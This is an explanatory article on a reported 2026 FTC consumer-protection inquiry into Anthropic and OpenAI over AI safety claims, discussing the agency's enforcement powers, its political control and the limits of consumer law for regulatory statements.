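The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) needs no new AI law to act against companies that deceive their customers. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began that summer. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, according to Axios, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how its models are designed.

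Under this law, investigators can compare a company's claims with its internal records, which no rival or journalist can demand to see. For example, they can check whether a developer advertised strong safeguards while its engineers reported that they don't work. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so it obtains an order and can seek large penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the agency accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order.

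The FTC is also subject to political control. President Trump removed its two Democratic commissioners in March 2025. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump had made chairman that January, is also a vice chair of the task force that is negotiating the accord with the same companies. Emil Michael, who tried to exclude Anthropic from defence work, is another vice chair. An investigation of Anthropic could therefore look like punishment even if it were justified. The best response would be to ask every developer the same questions and publish the findings.

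Consumer law also doesn't cover many of the statements companies make in the debate over regulation. It applies to what they tell customers, but the Constitution broadly protects what they tell legislators when they ask for or oppose a law. Because consumer law punishes broken promises, a cautious lawyer may also advise a developer to make fewer promises. Anthropic has promised and advertised more about safety than most of its competitors, so investigators have more of its statements to check.
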